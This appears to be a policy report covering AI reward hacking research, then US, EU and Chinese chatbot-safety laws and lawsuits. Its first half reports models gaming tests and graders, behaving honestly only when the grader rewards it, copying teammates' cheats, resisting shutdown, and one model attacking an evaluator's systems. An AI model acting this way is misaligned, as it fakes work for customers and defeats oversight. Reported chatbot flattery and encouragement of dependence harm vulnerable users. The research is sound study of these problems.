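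| Model | Test | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Large projects, one altered test | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Large projects, contradictory tests | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Large projects, contradictory tests | 50% |
| o3 | Large projects, contradictory tests | 49% |
| GPT-5 | Short problems, one altered test | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's impossible problems | 45%, or 37.5% when told not to cheat |
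| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's impossible problems | 37.5%, or 20% when told not to cheat |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Short problems, working alone | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Short problems, with a teammate's successful cheat in view | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best of these results, reporting the faulty test instead of cheating in all 84 runs. If the runs were independent, zero failures would put the upper limit on its true cheating rate at about 3.6%. The real limit is higher because Vaid ran each of 14 problems six times, so the runs were not fully independent.

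Developers' figures also need checking. Anthropic (2025) corrected the numbers for impossible coding tasks in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more than three months after publishing it.

### Cheating and capability

More capable models don't reliably cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more often on the large projects, with GPT-5 near the top. But among Anthropic's models, the newer and more capable Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend by capability across developers. It concluded that training methods probably have a considerable effect on cheating.

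Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model succeeded in cheating during training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model. It was also among the most capable models Anthropic had released.

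Capability probably affects the kind of cheating more than the amount. Weak models can hard-code a test's expected output, such as returning 14 for an input of 10, because this takes little skill. A stronger model has fewer failures to cover up, but it can find cheats that a monitor or customer is less likely to notice. A regulator who tested only models above a capability threshold would see the more inventive cheats and miss many of the crude ones.

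### A threshold that depends on a test

Cheating also undermines the capability tests on which thresholds depend. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
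| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it still judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but a company or regulator that wanted to set a threshold at, say, 40 hours could not have told from this test whether the model exceeded it. A capability-gated regime therefore has a reason to measure reward hacking even if it isn't meant to protect customers' software.

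Impossible tasks can also provoke behaviour that is dangerous in itself. AISI once misconfigured a hacking exercise so that no solution existed. The model kept pursuing the score and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The incident caused no damage, and AISI has since tightened its security.

### From cheating to other misconduct

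Training a model to cheat can change how it behaves elsewhere. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of gaming the grader in harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then gamed other graders, and GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to the training, such as trying to avoid being shut down. However, the examples were artificial, and the models learned by imitation, whereas cheating in commercial products usually emerges from reinforcement learning.

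*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study by Anthropic's researchers, came closer to real training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments that Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that were open to such cheats. Around the point where successful cheats passed 2%, the model's results worsened on all the misconduct tests at once. It deceived people more and became more willing to take harmful actions as an agent. Because the researchers had primed the model to cheat, the study shows what can happen in real training environments but does not show that it happened to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

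One explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking its instructions learns a general readiness to break instructions, as well as the specific trick of returning the expected value. This suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the developer changes the training instructions to permit the cheat, so that a model that cheats is no longer disobeying them. In Anthropic's study, this reduced the spread to other misconduct. The model still learns to cheat, so the remedy does less to protect customers' code than to prevent other misconduct, and later work has found that some unwanted effects can remain.

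Anthropic has since reported a smaller case from its normal training. A small fraction of the computer-use tasks for Claude Mythos 5.1 showed a login screen but gave no password, so the model could succeed only by guessing one or bypassing the login. Anthropic then tested for this behaviour in environments without that flaw. All its models tried to guess passwords in every run, and Mythos 5.1 took more serious unauthorised steps in about 20%. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

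### Behaving well for the grader

A model may behave honestly because it believes that honesty scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking, meaning that the model adjusts its behaviour to whatever the grader seems to reward. This differs from reward hacking because a model can special-case tests out of habit, without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave perfectly as long as it thinks the grader wants it to.

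The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of the same model and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The difference between the copies measures how far the model follows the grader:

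grader gap = rate when the grader favours the behaviour − rate when the grader opposes it

The opposing preference is needed because a model told only what the grader likes might assume that everyone else likes it too.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tested early and late versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one exercise, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish a coding task without it. The full paper reports how often the versions broke the promise.

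| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second honesty exercise showed the same pattern. The gap also tended to grow during training in a simpler test of coding style, where the grader and the users preferred different ways of writing the same code. Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. On one style choice, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original, though a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

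OpenAI never released these versions of o3, and safety training might have narrowed the gap. The invented documents may also have had unintended effects on the models. But the result is a reason to put less trust in release-blocking tests that measure only behaviour, because the late version would look honest to a tester if it expected the tester's grader to reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release.

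### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run coding agents in teams that share their work, and an agent that is honest when working alone may not be honest in a team. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and was told not to special-case that test. In the team experiments, the agent could also open a record of its teammates' submissions, most of which were labelled "accepted" or "rejected" based on whether they had passed the visible tests.

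A single accepted cheat in the record changed most agents' behaviour.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% in the first column is much higher than its 7% when working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Many companies probably include a similar sentence in their agents' instructions.

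OpenAI treats both GPT-5.6 models in the table as having High capability in cybersecurity and biology, so they are not below its thresholds. But the older GPT-4.1 was just as susceptible, and Vaid saw the same effect in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, but Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one good result doesn't show how a developer's models behave in general.

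Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, nearly always after seeing it marked as rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance. Agents seem to have learned how to cheat from the record and also to have taken it as a kind of permission.

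One planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

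Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected. That fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat and to 2 after two warnings. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so starting a new session may be a simple precaution.

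Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such outbreaks start in real companies. The experiments show that testing an agent alone can miss most of its cheating. Testers should also test the agent with access to other agents' graded work, and companies should mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

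### Who pays for a faked pass

The customer usually bears the loss from reward hacking first, because the developer charges for the agent's work whether or not the program is correct. Anthropic advised customers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to watch for unexpected changes to test files and to instruct the model to write general solutions. This advice was sensible, but it left part of the checking to customers, which reduced the work the agent saved them.

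A contract can shift the loss if it defines success carefully. If a hire shop agrees to pay a contractor once "all tests pass", the fake function may meet the terms. The shop would be better protected if the contract required the program to follow the written fee rule, let the shop run tests the contractor hadn't seen, and barred changes to the tests without approval. Customers can rarely negotiate any of this in an AI company's standard terms, and software terms commonly disclaim accuracy and cap the supplier's liability.

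Product liability law mostly doesn't cover losses like the shop's missing fees. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software, but it compensates individuals only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. American courts generally refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses. If an agent special-cased a test for an insulin pump, a patient injured as a result could have a claim, most obviously against the pump's manufacturer.

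Some engineering standards already guard against the problem without mentioning AI. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires engineers to trace tests to written requirements. For the most critical software, it also requires someone other than whoever wrote it to do much of the checking. This process should catch a function that returns the right answer for only three inputs. Ordinary business software rarely has to meet such a standard.

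Of the rules written for advanced AI, the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to covering reward hacking, but only as a possible source of systemic risk. It does not give the shop's owner a right to know how often the agent cheats.

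## Finding the laws that apply at any level of capability

No frontier regime covered the companion app built on a 70-billion-parameter open model. If its maker offered it across the United States and Europe, it would still be subject to a dozen or more state chatbot laws, the EU's ban on manipulative AI, and ordinary consumer and injury law. These apply regardless of how much computation was used to build the model or how well it does on a hacking test.

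Laws that apply at any level of capability have different triggers. A companion chatbot law applies because of the kind of product, and a child-safety law because of the user's age. Bans on deception or manipulation apply because of the practice itself, and negligence and product liability law because of an injury. One conversation can trigger several of these laws. If a chatbot tells a 14-year-old to hide her self-harm from her parents and she is then badly hurt, a lawyer might use all four kinds.

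For each law, a reader needs to know whom it binds, what conduct it covers, what someone would have to prove, and who may bring a case. The last point often matters most to an injured user, who can't sue under a law that only the state attorney general may enforce.

### Companion chatbot laws in the American states

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

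All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. Ten of them, all but New York's and Rhode Island's, add duties towards minors. These generally include reasonable measures to prevent sexual content, tricks that prolong use (such as points or rewards), and emotional manipulation and dependence. Protections for adults are mostly limited to the disclosure and the crisis protocol.

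The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while the other states' laws mostly require human-like features and a relationship that lasts over several conversations. A plain question-and-answer bot with no memory or persona could therefore be covered in Iowa but not in Oregon. Every law except Hawaii's also exempts bots with narrow uses, such as customer service. The exemptions deserve a close reading because technology companies have reportedly tried to get rules written in ways that exempt some of their key products (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*).

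Connecticut's law is unusual in that it forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, as Tobey and colleagues explain. Taken literally, this is a test of capability in the everyday sense. A provider could fail it with a model that hardly ever misbehaves, because almost any general chatbot will produce a harmful reply to some prompt. California's legislature passed a similar bill, *AB 1064*, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared that it would amount to a total ban for minors.

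### California's SB 243 and its replacement for children

Newsom signed SB 243 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025), which applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition doesn't mention how the company markets the product, so a general assistant like ChatGPT probably qualifies.

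The operator must tell users the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also say that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, the operator must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

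Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages equal to the greater of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation. This right is valuable, but it covers only the conduct the law names, so a chatbot could comply fully while praising every bad idea or trying to make users feel guilty each time they say goodbye.

A second law, SB 1119, fills much of that gap for children. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it is officially called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that admits under-18s must, from 1 July 2027, take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, or using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate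 to the context". By default, the operator must turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations, and limit a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Older teenagers can have memory if the operator adds effective safeguards. Apart from this exception, only a parent can change these settings.

Summaries of the law are not always reliable. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm. Under the text, operators can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line, although they must try to reach a parent if they learn that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. GovBuddy's own summary describes the required risk assessment as annual, but the text requires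 it before the operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot.

A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" the product's "functionality or performance". A regulator could argue that an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 met this definition because the product behaved differently for all its users. An operator would reply that the product's functions had not changed. The law would have been clearer if it had mentioned behaviour. The assessment must also cover severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child", which could exclude harm to an unusually vulnerable child.

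SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. Nothing in the text delays the deletion, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most Californian laws signed the year before, but the new safeguards start six months later. From January to June, operators in California seem to have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break, though the duties that protect users of all ages continue.

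Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company that negligently committed one violation affecting 2,000 children could owe $10 million. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, directly or through a parent, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. Large operators must have an independent audit by 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The maker of a small companion app would therefore have to follow the rules on flattery years before it needed an audit.

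### New York's ban on flattery

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a stricter law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law is broader than the ban on certain behaviour towards under-18s that Levy (2026) describes in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

It applies to operators of any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes most general chatbots. Bots for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics, and most assistants can. A separate exemption covers a business's internal use.

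The law lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". Clause (d) covers features that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The law defines neither word. Other clauses cover suggesting that the bot is human or has a personal relationship with the user, expressing personal opinions, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and encouraging secrecy or isolation. The list also includes using personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session.

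An operator may provide these features only if it doesn't know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't one. An operator that never checks ages fails the second condition, so it can't defend itself by saying it didn't know a user's age. The ban on flattery therefore also protects adults whose age the operator hasn't checked. To keep a flattering persona for adults in New York, a company must verify that they are adults, and a user's own statement that they are over 18 is not enough.

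To see how the flattery clause would work, suppose a 15-year-old in Buffalo tells a chatbot her age, pastes in a short story with a good first page and no ending, and asks whether she should enter it in a competition. One chatbot replies, "It's brilliant. You have a rare gift, and the judges will love it." Another replies, "I think your first page is strong, but the story stops before anything is settled. Write an ending before you send it."

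The first reply is flattery in any ordinary sense. The attorney general would not have to show that the company meant to flatter the girl or that she was harmed. She had given her age, so the company knew she was a minor. The company's most promising defence is that one gushing answer is an accident rather than one of the "design features" the law prohibits. Evidence that the company had trained the model on users' ratings, or had written a persona that praises everything, would weaken that defence. So would a poor score on a sycophancy test that the company had run and ignored.

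The second reply should pass clause (d), because the praise is accurate and comes with a criticism. But clause (c) covers outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, even when the user asks for an opinion. The reply begins with "I think", so on a literal reading the more honest reply is also unlawful. The company could fix this by deleting those two words, but the example shows that a chatbot can give good advice and still break the law through its phrasing.

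California's SB 1119 would treat the two replies more sensibly. The first praises the story more than its quality warrants, and the second does not. The law has no clause on opinions, and because it requires only reasonable measures, one bad reply would not prove a violation.

Some replies are harder to classify than either of these. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) finds no direct answer in the law's text on whether "That's a smart question" would be prohibited. It adds that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety.

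Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A court can order the company to stop, repay money, give up profits, pay damages, or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. It can also impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but the law does not define what counts as a single violation. If each flattering reply counted separately, 400 replies could lead to a $10 million penalty. If the design feature counted as one violation, the maximum would be $25,000, which is trivial for a large company.

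The attorney general can write rules to settle such points and can designate further features as simulating companionship. According to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, her office helped develop the bill, so it presumably has views on what the terms mean. Until it publishes them, a cautious operator would test its model for sycophancy on minors' accounts and keep the results.

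### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress could override all of these state laws, so anyone relying on one should check for new federal legislation first. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and in a December 2025 executive order he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, however, and this one exempted child safety laws from those he asked Congress to override. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

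Several federal proposals would change the position, in different directions:

- A House draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A law on how a finished chatbot treats children might survive that wording.
- The House passed a package of child safety measures at the end of June, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports.
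- A Senate committee later approved its own four proposals, some of them covering chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, several senators had called the House package "toothless".
- The SAFE KIDS Act, which two senators introduced in June, would set federal rules for chatbot providers and responds partly to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
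- A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes.

None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. If one does, its effect will depend more on how it defines the state laws it displaces than on its title. A phrase such as "laws regulating AI models" might leave companion chatbot laws in force, while "laws regulating AI systems" would probably displace them. General consumer-protection and injury law often survives this kind of federal override, but a drafter who wants it to survive should say so expressly.

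### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulation by AI systems of any size. It binds companies that put an AI system on the market and organisations that use one, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce it. People who have been harmed can complain to these authorities, but the Act itself gives them no right to damages.

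Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour. Both apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

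The requirement of intent is weaker than it looks. Either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour is enough, and the Act's preamble explains that the provider need not have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" still makes Article 5(1)(a) harder to apply to a tendency that nobody planned. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban partly solve this, because they recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewards them. Williams and colleagues produced such a model in their experiment with simulated users. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't contain the word "purposefully", so it is usually the better provision to use when the person affected is a child.

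The requirement of significant harm is the larger obstacle. A companion app that keeps a teenager talking for another minute by making her feel guilty for leaving has probably not harmed her enough. The case is much stronger if the app does this every night until she stops sleeping and drops her friends, because the preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time. An adult who is merely lonely has a weaker claim under Article 5(1)(b), because loneliness is not on its list of vulnerabilities. Ordinary flattery would rarely meet either test, but a chatbot's flattery might if it repeatedly confirmed a user's delusions and the user stopped taking medication as a result.

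No authority appears to have fined a companion chatbot under Article 5 so far. Other EU laws may be easier to use:

- In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million, partly because the app had no effective age checks. That was a formal finding under privacy law, and the regulator did not have to prove that anyone had become dependent.
- The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers, with extra protection for groups who are vulnerable because of age, illness or credulity. The European Commission's guidance treats a decision to keep using an online service as a commercial one, so the directive could cover an app that pressures users who say goodbye.
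- The revised Product Liability Directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a person whom a chatbot had made clinically ill could claim compensation, but a person who was only unhappier could not.

### The proposed EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a law that addresses dependence directly. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) examines Article 14 of the proposal. Providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they were small or very small companies, monitor them afterwards. On social networks, video platforms and games, a chatbot could not switch itself on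 or be displayed prominently to minors.

The proposal has no capability threshold, and the word "likely" would let a regulator act before a child is harmed. But the provider would have to predict dependence, and Roeingh points out that the line between attachment and dependence is unclear. The same design could also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The best available evidence, such as Kirk's trial, is about adults, so providers would have to combine it with behaviour tests and monitoring.

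Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly address training, where agreeable and human-like replies often originate. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the article covers "system behaviours" regardless of their cause. A provider that trained a model to be clingy would have a weak defence if it argued that no designer had added clinginess as a feature. Still, requiring providers to examine the reward signal would catch the problem earlier.

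Whether to allow memory is a harder choice. By default, the proposal would stop chatbots from reusing what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, since memory can make the relationship feel continuous. It allows reuse for safety, because a chatbot that has no record of a child's suicidal thoughts may miss a crisis the next day. California's law has a similar exception. New York's clause on old information has none, which could discourage operators from using the information that matters most to a child's safety.

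The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on the KIDS Act and can change it. Until they agree, it gives nobody an enforceable right.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates AI companions through its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. In December 2025 it published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft applied to adults as well as children, which made it broader than most of the American laws.

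The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. Providers had to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene when these became extreme. They also had to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave, and have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide. Minors needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. A service had to pass a security assessment once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. This requirement depended on how many people the service could affect, not on what the model could do.

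The regulator has since finalised the measures. Many English-language accounts still describe the draft, so a provider should take the exact duties, age rules and numbers from the final text. The government is the main enforcer, and it can order changes to a service or suspend it. This can be faster than a lawsuit, but the same system also controls political speech, so a country that copied the rules on dependence would need to separate them from the rules on content.

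### Lawsuits over deaths

Most of what the public knows about chatbots' possible role in deaths comes from allegations in lawsuits that families have filed. A judge who lets a case proceed has usually decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and cases that settle normally end without a ruling on the facts.

The first prominent case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into an intense, sexualised relationship and had failed to protect him. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling helped later plaintiffs,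 but the judge did not find that the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

Garcia never had to, because Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, settled several lawsuits over harm to minors in early 2026, some of them concerning deaths, as the New York State Senate notes. By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their 16-year-old son and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to foster dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued in court that Adam got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Some news reports state that he acted on tips from ChatGPT, while Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots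 For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* describes the link as his family's allegation.

Causation is the hardest thing to prove in such cases. Plaintiffs must usually show that the death would not have happened without the chatbot's conduct, although suicide normally has several causes and many users were already in distress. Transcripts and internal documents can show what the model wrote and what the company knew. The tests from earlier sections could help answer the narrower question of whether a safer design was available. If another model nearly always discouraged self-harm in the same conversation, the company could hardly claim that its own model's failure was unavoidable. No court appears to have found after a trial that a chatbot caused one of these deaths.

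### Consumer-protection cases

Regulators can avoid part of this problem by suing over a practice instead of a death. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices, and most states have a similar law. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. For a product aimed at children, the test is how a child would understand the practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

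Deception is easier to prove when a company has made a promise. If it advertises an AI companion as safe for teenagers while its own tests show that the companion encourages isolation, the regulator can compare the advertisement with the test results. The risk of such a case gives companies a reason to say little about their models' behaviour. An unfairness claim doesn't require a promise, but the regulator must show substantial injury, and a user's inflated opinion of their business plan probably doesn't qualify.

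Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Levy, they allege that its chatbot violated consumer-protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports the states' allegations that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The allegations are unproven, but the suit shows that a state can bring a case about delusion and dependence under a general law, without a companion chatbot statute.

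The Federal Trade Commission has so far gathered information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A subpoena is a stronger step, but it isn't a finding that a company broke the law. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. If the inquiries lead to a settlement, the Commission could require regular tests for sycophancy or dependence, which would bind the company even though no statute mentions such tests.

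### Objections to the new laws

*Age checks.* To protect children, a company must find out which users are children, and that usually means collecting information about everybody. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology think tank, calls age verification an ineffective approach borrowed from social media law and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. To limit the intrusion, New York requires operators to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them, and to delete the information after the check. California lets an operator avoid the check by giving every user the protections meant for children. For rules against flattery and guilt-tripping, California's option seems better than any age check, since few adults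 would object to losing either.

*Free expression.* The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that the New York bill raised serious constitutional concerns. American courts are wary of laws that restrict lawful speech because of its content, even to protect children. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but that law covered material children have no right to see, and they clearly do have a right to hear praise and opinions. A state can answer that it is regulating the design of a product, and the Florida ruling in the Character.AI case gives that answer some support. New York can probably defend barring a chatbot from claiming to be human. Its limits on flattery would be harder to defend, and its limits on personal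 opinions hardest. If a court struck down one clause, the law's severability section should preserve the rest.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Supporters can point out that words like "deceptive" and "unreasonable" were also vague until courts and regulators had applied them for decades. That would be a fair answer for a law with modest penalties, but it is less convincing here because a company could owe $25,000 for each reply and must comply within ten weeks of the governor's signature. The attorney general could largely meet the objection by publishing examples of permitted and prohibited replies.

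*A patchwork of laws.* Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that differing rules will complicate compliance without protecting children much. The main duties overlap a good deal, so a large company can often follow the strictest version everywhere. But Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to respond more strongly to users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, while New York restricts the use of what a user disclosed in an earlier session. An operator might have to build different memory systems for different states, and a small one might leave the market instead. A federal law could solve this, but one that overrode the state laws and required only disclosure would remove the only American statutes that mention flattery.

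*Liability.* The Business Council also complained that the New York bill allowed private lawsuits with punitive damages and held companies strictly liable for conduct that wasn't deceptive. Legislators accepted part of the objection, since the final text has no private right to sue, but it still requires no proof of deception or harm for most of the twelve features. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, defended it by pointing to deaths like Adam Raine's. Those deaths are a good argument for the clauses on self-harm and secrecy, but the better evidence for the flattery clause is that sycophantic replies changed ordinary adults' judgement in experiments.

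### Routes for minors and adults

The table lists the main routes in the United States and the EU. "Consumer law" means the Federal Trade Commission Act and similar state laws in the US column, and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in the EU column.

| Behaviour | User | United States | European Union | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
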